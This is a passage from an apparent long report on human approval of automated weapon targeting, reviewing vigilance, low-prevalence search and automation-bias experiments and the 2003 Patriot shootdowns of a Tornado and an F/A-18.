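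Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of other creatures, which drew more false reports. When they compared only the responses to targets and these lures, they found that observers still became stricter about reporting a target over time but did not lose sensitivity. Critics objected to both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

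Newer analyses estimate lapses separately. Klein and Feltmate describe one that found all three changes at once, and a reanalysis of a large data set in which lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. They expect several causes to operate together, with the mix depending on the task. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, propose a faster way to separate these causes. Observers watch a stream of images, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and report the few that last 1,120. Detection declines within three minutes, so an experimenter can reproduce the decline many times in one session. This task also currently produces few false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the instructions or rewards to increase them.

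One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people often begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer until their rate of reporting matches what they see. An analysis of 30 studies supported this explanation. A weapon crew that came from exercises full of simulated errors might likewise begin a deployment by questioning many nominations and gradually stop, without getting tired or careless.

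Mackworth's double step was gone in an instant, however, while a nomination, like an X-ray, usually stays on the screen until somebody acts. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline during a watch when signals remain in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) makes the same distinction between fleeting signals and medical images that stay up until the examiner moves on.

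### Rare targets in visual search

Cancer screening and baggage inspection involve long runs of images with nothing to find. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Their observers searched cluttered displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

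Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The participants were twenty young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds.

| Experiment | Displays with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% |
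| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50% | 4% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 10% | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 2% | 10% |

The group without corrections also made fewer false reports as tools became rarer, on 0.70, 0.22 and 0.06 percent of displays without a tool. Combined with the misses, these rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, so the observers could tell the displays apart equally well but needed more evidence to report a tool when tools were rare. The likelihood ratio they required rose about 19-fold from the condition where tools were most common to the one where they were rarest, while the odds against a tool rose 49-fold. This change was in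 the direction that is optimal under detection theory, but smaller than the optimal amount. These figures are rough because the rarest condition produced only about six false reports among ten people.

At 2 percent prevalence, letting observers correct their responses reduced misses from 27 to 10 percent, with no sign of extra false reports. A change of criterion alone could not do this. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers had often noticed the tool just after pressing the habitual "absent" key. In the group without corrections, responses were on average 231 milliseconds faster just before a miss than just before a detection. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people still often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. For a weapon, a correction key is useful only if the operator can cancel the approval before launch or abort the missile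 afterwards.

The low-prevalence effect is well established. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists replications with letters, driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity did not change reliably.

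The average of 1.8 may be too high. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier cause. They also had usable data from fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

The criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people got feedback after each display on whether they had answered correctly. Caruso and colleagues think that people learn how rare the targets are from constant confirmation that nothing was there. In experiments on road hazards and on abnormal blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback.

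*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering on the displays that contained one, and people missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

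Dewis and colleagues still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because several of their models fitted about equally well. They assigned prevalence at random but could not assign mind wandering, which they measured from participants' own reports. Their result is also compatible with the meta-analysis, because a person who stops attending and keeps pressing "absent" detects fewer targets and makes fewer false reports, which can look like a stricter criterion in the data.

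Rarity also matters for each type of target separately. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted test cases helped people detect mainly the type of target that the tests contained. A crew that often catches false tracks caused by radar interference may therefore still miss its first friendly jet with a dead transponder.

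### Alarms that are often false

Studies of alarms examine the opposite case, in which the machine is often wrong. In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz applied Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to warnings, and researchers now speak of a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly to warnings with a low predictive value, meaning that a small share of the warnings were true.

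Wickens and Colcombe explain that Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when it does not. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both, whereas misses reduced only reliance. An authorization step involves only compliance, because the reviewer sees only the targets the system nominates.

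Wickens and Colcombe tested the tradeoff between false alarms and misses on student pilots, who kept a cursor on target while a display warned them about approaching aircraft. The warning system was correct for three-quarters of the aircraft in both experiments, but it made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the warnings, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can have good reason to accept extra false alarms.

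That conclusion may not extend to very unreliable alarms. In the basic version of the warning system, only 22 percent of warnings were false in the first experiment and 28 percent in the second, whereas well over half may be false in some air traffic control systems.

Some people keep responding to an alarm even when it is sometimes false. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students steer a simulated drill while an alarm signaled when to check a cart in a hidden window. Four versions of the alarm had the same sensitivity but had false alarm rates between 3 and 15 percent. The students responded to about 97 percent of alarms, with no reliable difference between versions.

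The students' payoffs explain why. Steering the drill earned three minerals a second and dispatching a full cart earned 100, so a student who looked at the cart for two seconds gave up at most six minerals. Looking would have been worthwhile even if only 7 percent of the alarms were true, and in every version more than half were. Zuniga and colleagues also attribute the result to how little the students lost by checking. Checking is much riskier for an air defense crew, because a missile keeps approaching while the crew investigates.

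Slow responses at work can also have good reasons. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined how air traffic controllers deal with automated safety alerts. Some controllers acted independently of the alert, and others waited for more information before responding to it. An observer who counted only prompt responses would record both groups as ignoring the system. Delay alone is therefore poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect among controllers, though these findings do not rule one out.

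Acknowledging an alarm is equally poor evidence that somebody has checked it. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* describes engineers in industrial control rooms who accept an alarm first and then quickly decide whether to ignore it, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate. Even when they suspect it needs investigation, they may try to cancel it just to see what happens. A log that records only the button press would not show which of these the engineer did.

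### How the same crew can ignore alarms and approve by habit

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and they learn to approve a machine's nominations when its errors are rare. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of an experiment that tested the second situation with simulated baggage. When 98 percent of the bags contained a target, observers became more willing to report one and made more false alarms. They did not answer "present" any faster, so haste does not explain the mistakes. The parallel error for a weapon crew is approving a harmless object as a target because almost everything the machine has nominated so far was hostile.

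The missile example from detection theory shows how easily a crew could move between the two situations. It assumed 41,000 friendly sorties and a machine that nominates 99 percent of missiles. The table varies the number of missiles and the share of friendly sorties the machine misclassifies.

| Missiles | Friendly sorties misclassified | Right nominations | Wrong nominations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
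| 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 891 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 32% |
| 9 | 1 in 100 | 8.9 | 410 | 98% |

During the heavy attack in the top row, wrong nominations are about as rare as cancers in breast screening, and the danger is that the crew will approve nominations out of habit. In the bottom row, a fault or a badly chosen threshold has made the machine a hundred times more likely to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so the crew has good reason to doubt every nomination and may hesitate when the target is a real missile.

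Both problems can also occur on the same shift. Suppose that a system nominates 100 targets as ballistic missiles, of which 99 are real, and 100 as cruise missiles, of which five are real. About half of its nominations are right overall, but that average describes neither category. The crew learns to approve ballistic missile nominations and dismiss cruise missile nominations, so it is poorly prepared for the one false ballistic missile and the five real cruise missiles.

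Crews that ignore alarms and crews that approve by habit need opposite remedies. Designers can give crews more reason to act on alarms by cutting false ones or making each alarm quicker to check. Crews that approve by habit need more reason to doubt the system, and fewer machine errors would give them less. Telling crews to trust the system might help when they dismiss real missiles but would do harm when they approve firing on friendly aircraft, and telling them to be skeptical has the reverse effect.

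A machine could instead show a confidence level for each nomination, so that the crew knows when to look harder. Wickens and Colcombe tested this by adding a middle warning level for close cases and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard.

Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In 1,000 displays, that amounts to 35 missed targets in the first case and three in the second. If a reviewer of nominations behaved the same way, a more accurate machine would lead to far fewer wrong attacks even though the reviewer caught a smaller share of its errors, so these findings are not a reason to keep a machine inaccurate.

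### From students to weapon crews

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers who made hundreds of quick decisions with nothing serious at stake, but the tendency to adjust to base rates seems to carry over to professionals. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional searchers (radiologists and airport security officers). In one study they discuss, experts in identifying abnormal blood cells shifted their criterion when they received feedback, as novices did. Task training alone is therefore unlikely to protect a weapon crew from this tendency.

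The miss rates carry over less well, partly because professionals work at different speeds. Fleck and Mitroff's observers took less than three seconds per display, and airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, and Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence had no significant effect on their accuracy. A crew with a minute to examine a single track works more like a radiologist, while an officer with a long queue of nominations works more like a screener and is probably more susceptible to the prevalence effect.

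Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem, because few use targets as rare as a good classifier's errors could be. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays. A good classifier under heavy attack could produce wrong nominations a tenth as often, and any particular kind of error would be rarer still. The smartphone game had targets that rare, but its players were not trying to prevent a real attack.

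Higher stakes could make crews more careful. Kunar and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation reduced the low-prevalence effect, and a soldier who might kill an ally has a stronger motive than a student working for course credit. But Mackworth's appeals for extra attention failed, and Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed 31 percent of rare tools despite a warning against automatically responding "absent."

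The experiments also do not establish how long a crew can safely stay on watch. Vigilance can decline within three minutes or half an hour, depending on the task. The US Transportation Security Administration limits officers to 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from and proposed experiments to test whether it was right.

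Stanton cites Moray's suggestion that operators who know a system better are less likely to discover an abnormal state, because they predict its readings from past experience instead of looking at the current ones. Students who use an unfamiliar display for an hour can't develop that habit, so short experiments would not detect it.

Crews also get different feedback than laboratory participants, who may learn the right answer within a second. After a real engagement, a crew may wait days for an investigation or never find out what it hit. The meta-analysis suggests that a crew without feedback would shift its criterion less than one told after every engagement that the target had been hostile. But the crew without feedback would also have no way to discover that it had begun to approve wrong nominations.

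## Experiments in which people decide whether to fire on a machine's advice

Unlike the vigilance and search experiments, some experiments have asked people to decide whether to fire, given a possible target and a machine's assessment of it. Some of these include cases in which the machine is wrong, and their results allow at least a rough estimate of how often people approve correct and incorrect nominations.

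### Soldiers firing live ammunition with a faulty aid

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested whether an electronic aid would keep soldiers from shooting at their own side. In the fall of 2002, twelve US Army military police fired live ammunition at pop-up targets on a range in Maryland. Targets in standard US camouflage represented friends, and those in a tiger-stripe pattern represented enemies. Each run had ten enemies and five friends, and each target stayed up for three to four seconds or until a soldier hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to minimize shots at friends.

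The aid imitated a system then under development, in which a laser on the rifle queries a transponder on the other soldier's helmet. After pressing a switch, the shooter heard either "friend" or "unknown" in a headset. As with IFF on aircraft, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. In some runs the aid recognized all five friends, and in others it recognized three and returned "unknown" for the other two. The soldiers knew beforehand which version they had. Kogler also varied how well they could see by giving them goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

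With no aid, the soldiers shot 83 of the 180 friends that appeared. The faulty aid, which missed two friends in five, cut that by more than half, to 38 of 180. With the perfect aid, they shot none of 180.

For an authorization step, the important cases are the friends that the aid failed to recognize, because there the soldier was the only remaining safeguard. Nobody shot more than two friends in any run with the faulty aid, and nobody shot a friend when the aid was perfect, so the soldiers probably shot only friends labeled "unknown." On that assumption, Kogler's counts for each soldier give these rates:

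| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Mislabeled friends shot, faulty aid | Enemies shot, no aid | Enemies shot, faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 90% | 87% |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 84% | 88% |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 24 (71%) | 86% | 88% |
| All | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 87% | 88% |

If an "unknown" reply counts as a nomination, the soldiers approved 88 percent of correct nominations and 53 percent of wrong ones. They were not rubber-stamping, but how well they told correct nominations from wrong ones depended on what they could see. Among "unknown" targets, their d′, a measure of that ability, was about 1.4 with the clearest goggles and 0.6 with the darkest.

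Kogler attributed the extra friendly fire in the dark to over-reliance on the aid. After each run, the soldiers estimated how much they had relied on the aid and how much on their eyes. When the aid was faulty, their estimated reliance on it rose from an average of 40 percent with the clearest goggles to 77 percent with the darkest. But through the darkest goggles, soldiers shot 68 percent of friends when they had no aid and 71 percent when the aid gave a wrong reply, so poor vision explains most of the extra friendly fire.

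The soldiers were also less willing to fire than simple detection theory recommends. Because ten of every twelve "unknown" replies concerned an enemy, a shooter who considered shooting a friend and sparing an enemy equally bad, and saw no better than these soldiers, should have fired at about 66 percent of mislabeled friends with the clearest goggles and 99 percent with the darkest. The orders to spare friends may explain the soldiers' restraint. These figures are rough because they pool twelve people and only 24 mislabeled friends for each type of goggles. Some enemies also went down before the soldier could fire, so the rate of right approvals partly measures speed.

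### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler's soldiers knew how often their aid failed, but people without that knowledge may not notice how unreliable an aid is. In an earlier laboratory study that Kogler describes, Dzindolet and colleagues asked college students to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of military terrain, with an aid that was 60, 75 or 100 percent reliable. Even at the lowest reliability, the students more often relied on the aid too much than too little, and they did not seem especially sensitive to how reliable it was. However, they only had to detect soldiers, not decide whether to shoot them.

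In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 24 people decided whether to fire in a simulated shooting task, using an aid that returned "friend" or "unknown." Half of them knew how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their criterion for firing more appropriately when its reliability changed. But to both fire on fewer friends and miss fewer enemies, a shooter has to get better at telling the two apart.

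*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes three Canadian experiments on trust in combat identification aids. People's trust guided how they used the aid, even though it did not always match the aid's reliability. In the third experiment, a graphic that visibly degraded as the information became less reliable raised sensitivity. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the target's identity rather than showing them separately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published work on displays of this kind in 2011. The Canadian results contrast with those of Wickens and Colcombe, whose extra warning level for uncertain cases brought pilots no overall benefit. The benefit of a confidence display may depend on how much effort it takes to read.

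Researchers have also tested aids that are biased toward one answer. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, the aid was biased toward hostile targets, biased toward friendly ones, or unbiased. The aid helped people find targets, especially at night. Their criterion for calling a target hostile shifted with the aid's bias, but less than it ideally should have. Landy describes the same underadjustment in simpler experiments. Justin Hollands, one of the Canadian researchers, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Disclosing a bias can therefore strengthen its influence, which helps only if the bias reflects the mix of targets present.

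Aids that mark friends can make people more willing to shoot at everyone else. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared a rifle-mounted query system with blue-force tracking, which shows users the reported positions of friendly units. Both aids increased hits on enemies and reduced shots at friends. But blue-force tracking also made people more inclined to fire, perhaps because a place with no friendly marker looked safe to fire on. If so, a friend whose position the system had not received would be in more danger than without the aid.

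### Facts about a target or advice on what to do

A status display gives the operator facts about a target, such as its speed or the lack of a transponder reply. A recommendation display proposes an answer, such as "hostile" or "engage." In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a simulated air defense task in which people identified aircraft. Some participants received status information, some a recommendation, some both and some neither. Both kinds of aid helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, people who received a recommendation did worse than those who received only status information.

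Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in 2007. Eighteen people did a simulated command and control task, matching enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of the software organized the relevant information, and three others recommended choices. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more in the versions that recommended choices. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, errors reduced accuracy in every version. In another simulated battlefield experiment, with sessions of 10 and 30 minutes, wrong recommendations again did more harm than wrong information.

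A likely reason is that someone who receives facts still has to work out what they mean, and may notice that they do not fit together. A recommendation lets the person skip that work, and the more often recommendations are right, the less reason the person has to do it. Kogler's aid provided status, since "unknown" did not indicate whether a soldier should fire. A nomination is by definition a recommendation, so a person asked to authorize one is in the less favorable arrangement.

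Status displays can also be unsafe. A "hostile missile" symbol looks like a fact but contains the computer's conclusion, and an operator who treats it as raw evidence gains nothing from seeing status instead of a recommendation. Crocoll and Coury's comparison supports showing operators what the sensors measured, rather than presenting the computer's conclusion as if it were a measurement.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

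In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a robot adviser that agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. The first experiment had 135 undergraduates in a laboratory, and the second had 423 US adults online.

Participants saw eight aerial pictures one after another, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol that marked enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said from memory which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to launch a missile. There were 12 trials, with no time limit on the answers and no feedback on whether they were right. To convey the stakes, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction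 left by a drone strike. The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent. They changed their decision about whether to kill at similar rates, 62 and 67 percent. The students' first answers were 72 percent accurate, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 54 percent. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

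These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the students told good advice from bad. If their first answers were as accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed as on the others, they switched to the robot's answer 72 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.5. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 62 percent for right advice and 70 percent for wrong advice. That conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' analysis, which found that people in both experiments were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong. The assumption about first answers is therefore probably false for the online experiment.

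When the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement carried no information. A second opinion can therefore make an operator more confident in a wrong decision. The robot's appearance mattered little. A humanoid robot had the same influence in person as on a screen, and online participants followed it only slightly more often than a plain machine that displayed its answers as text.

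Holbrook and colleagues interpret these results as a strong tendency to overtrust AI, but the participants behaved more reasonably than that suggests. The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believes that should usually defer to the robot. They also had little chance to correct this belief. If a participant was right 70 percent of the time and the robot 90 percent, and their errors were independent, they would still disagree on about four trials in 12, and on six or more about one time in five. Six disagreements were therefore weak evidence that the robot was guessing. The participants' mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was competent, and a new crew with an untested classifier could make the same mistake.

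The experiment differs from an authorization step in two ways. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the robot's, whereas a weapon crew usually sees the machine's verdict first, so the experiment may understate compliance. Participants were also less willing to abandon the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy," so the robot's advice could stop a strike more easily than start one. Because a wrong nomination is advice to start a strike, the experiment may overstate how often people would approve one.

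### Experience with AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most likely to follow such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents decided whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing.

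Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, they may have switched to the advised answer in as many as 46 percent of disagreements, a somewhat lower rate than in the drone experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI into an index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent for people with some background, and fell to 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little experience trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

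The curve alone does not establish that last point, because it includes switches after both good and bad advice. A person who ignores all advice rarely switches but does not distinguish good advice from bad. Better evidence comes from respondents who had done poorly in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was right changed it from wrong to right. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent did. This suggests that background knowledge helped weak performers separate good advice from bad. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a background in AI, so something that goes with it, such as general skill at tests, might explain the difference.

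People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Respondents who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. The average respondent got 2.65 of the 5 rounds right, little better than guessing between the two possible answers. Trained aircraft spotters would have more reason to trust their own judgment.

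### Seconds to decide

Short deadlines come up in most arguments about human control. Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that time-critical work can worsen automation bias.

A deadline can do this damage in two ways. People with less time collect less evidence of their own, so by the square-root rule their judgment gets worse even if they use everything they have seen. They may also stop consulting their own evidence and rely on the aid, although according to detection theory some extra reliance is correct after only a glance at the target. To distinguish these effects, an experimenter has to vary only the number of seconds allowed and compare both approval rates.

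In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, respondents had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, which also hid more of the airplane and always came second. In the harder rounds, respondents switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The increase could come from the shorter time, the worse picture or fatigue. The figure also combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether people judged worse or only relied more on the AI.

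Kogler's soldiers had three to four seconds per target, and a query to the aid took an average of 1.9 seconds, but the query hardly interfered with their own inspection. They fired at enemies after an average of 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without it, and their d′ for "unknown" targets was about 1.1, compared with 1.2 for all targets without the aid. They could keep looking at the target while they waited for the reply. An operator who has to look away from the evidence to read the machine's reply would lose that advantage.

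More time to decide does not always help. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could deliberate for as long as they liked, but they still followed random advice more than half the time. The symbol they needed to remember had already disappeared, so they had nothing new to examine. A longer pause before authorization improves judgment only if the operator can use it to check something.

A high workload may have a similar effect to a deadline, since it also leaves less attention for checking. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reported in 2026 that aviators complied with automation more when their cognitive workload was higher. The aviators were not deciding whether to fire, but an air defense crew facing several tracks at once also has a high workload.

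### Recent experiments on military tasks

The same USAARL study found that trust questionnaires were not enough to predict how aviators would use automation. This matters because some other recent work relies on what people say about a machine.

The 2025 field study *Robots in the moral loop* compared robot and human advisers in a military decision with a moral conflict. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether a program could understand morality. Some accepted its information but not its advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These comments do not show whether the advice changed the decision, because a person can adopt a machine's answer and sincerely explain it with their own reasons. The moral conflict was also obvious to every participant, whereas a crew that mistakes an aircraft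 for a missile has no reason to think it faces one.

Fatigue can also make an operator's confidence less reliable. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people looked for undersea threats with and without a system that pointed out possible targets. They used the cues in a reasonably well-calibrated way, but at times of day when they were alert, they detected and classified threats no better with the cues than without. With the cues, their detection did not get worse as they tired. However, fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore assure a commander that a harmless target is a threat.

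### Simulated stakes and frequent errors

Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die, and people might check more carefully before a real killing. Holbrook and colleagues' participants reported taking the task seriously, and their reluctance to change the answer "civilian" supports those reports, but a student who made a mistake faced no harm.

Real stakes might not make people more cautious, however. None of these participants risked being hit by a missile if they refused to fire. For a crew facing that risk, detection theory predicts a more lenient criterion and a higher wrong approval rate. An officer who approves strikes from a distant headquarters faces less personal danger, so the experiments may resemble that job more than the work of a missile battery crew under attack.

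The choice of participants raises a similar doubt. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that relatively low-level personnel identify airplanes and that the public should do it about as well. However, they also found that better performers switched less, which counts against this defense. Training is not a complete answer either, since Kogler's military police all had at least a marksman rating and had practiced with the targets. When they had no aid, they still shot a third of the friendly targets, even through the clearest goggles.

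A more serious objection is that the machines in these experiments may have been wrong far more often than a fielded classifier would be. The drone-strike robot gave random advice, the airplane adviser was wrong about half the time, and one in six of the faulty rifle aid's "unknown" replies concerned a friend. People would have better grounds for following a more accurate classifier, and more practice in doing so. The experiments may therefore understate how often people would approve a good weapon's wrong recommendations, even though the number of wrong attacks would be smaller. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's finding that wrong recommendations did relatively more harm when the software was usually right is some evidence for this, as is the low-prevalence effect.

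## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot crews faced the choice that those experiments simulated, with real missiles coming in and thousands of friendly aircraft overhead. Of the eleven targets they fired on, nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. In both cases, a launch still required human action after the computer had classified the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire but had almost no evidence to base a refusal on. According to the most detailed account of the F/A-18 case, an officer gave an order without realizing that it would launch the missile.

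### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is approval-required control, and its automatic mode is veto-only control. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce a ten-step scale of automation on which these two arrangements are steps five and six. They describe an operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer. It is hard for the operator to know when to take control back.

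The two modes have very different origins. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air, where a computer is more likely to misjudge a track. Hawley's early studies found the automatic rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous cases. They also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

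Ballistic missiles changed that practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, and soldiers at first had no role in decisions to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. On January 18, two days before the first real missile attack in the area, Patriots began reacting to false targets that soldiers believed were incoming missiles. Units later changed to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

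Crews had seen Patriot report nonexistent missiles twelve years before the shootdowns, and had responded by restoring an approval step. But in Hawley's account, apparent success against the Scuds made the Army as a whole complacent, and it came to rely on automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley argued against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, without effect. In 2003, Patriot units again engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode while operators monitored.

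### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when the Patriot missile hit. The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, and its crew was watching for those when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target.

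The British board of inquiry, as summarized by the Ministry of Defence, did not specify which mode the battery was in, but it treated the launch as the crew's decision. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," had followed its rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

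The crew's first piece of evidence was the symbol on the screen. The classification criteria were so broad that a jet descending toward an airfield could meet them, because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat in Iraq.

The second piece of evidence was the lack of an IFF reply, which the computer had already used in its classification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission.

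All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, and the board concluded that the lack of these codes made the accident more likely. Having them might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. Without its own data link, the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also suspected that the poor connection had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes, which would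 have given the crew a separate way to identify friendly aircraft.

The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew might then have seen its symbol change, whereas studying the same symbol more closely would have helped little. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms.

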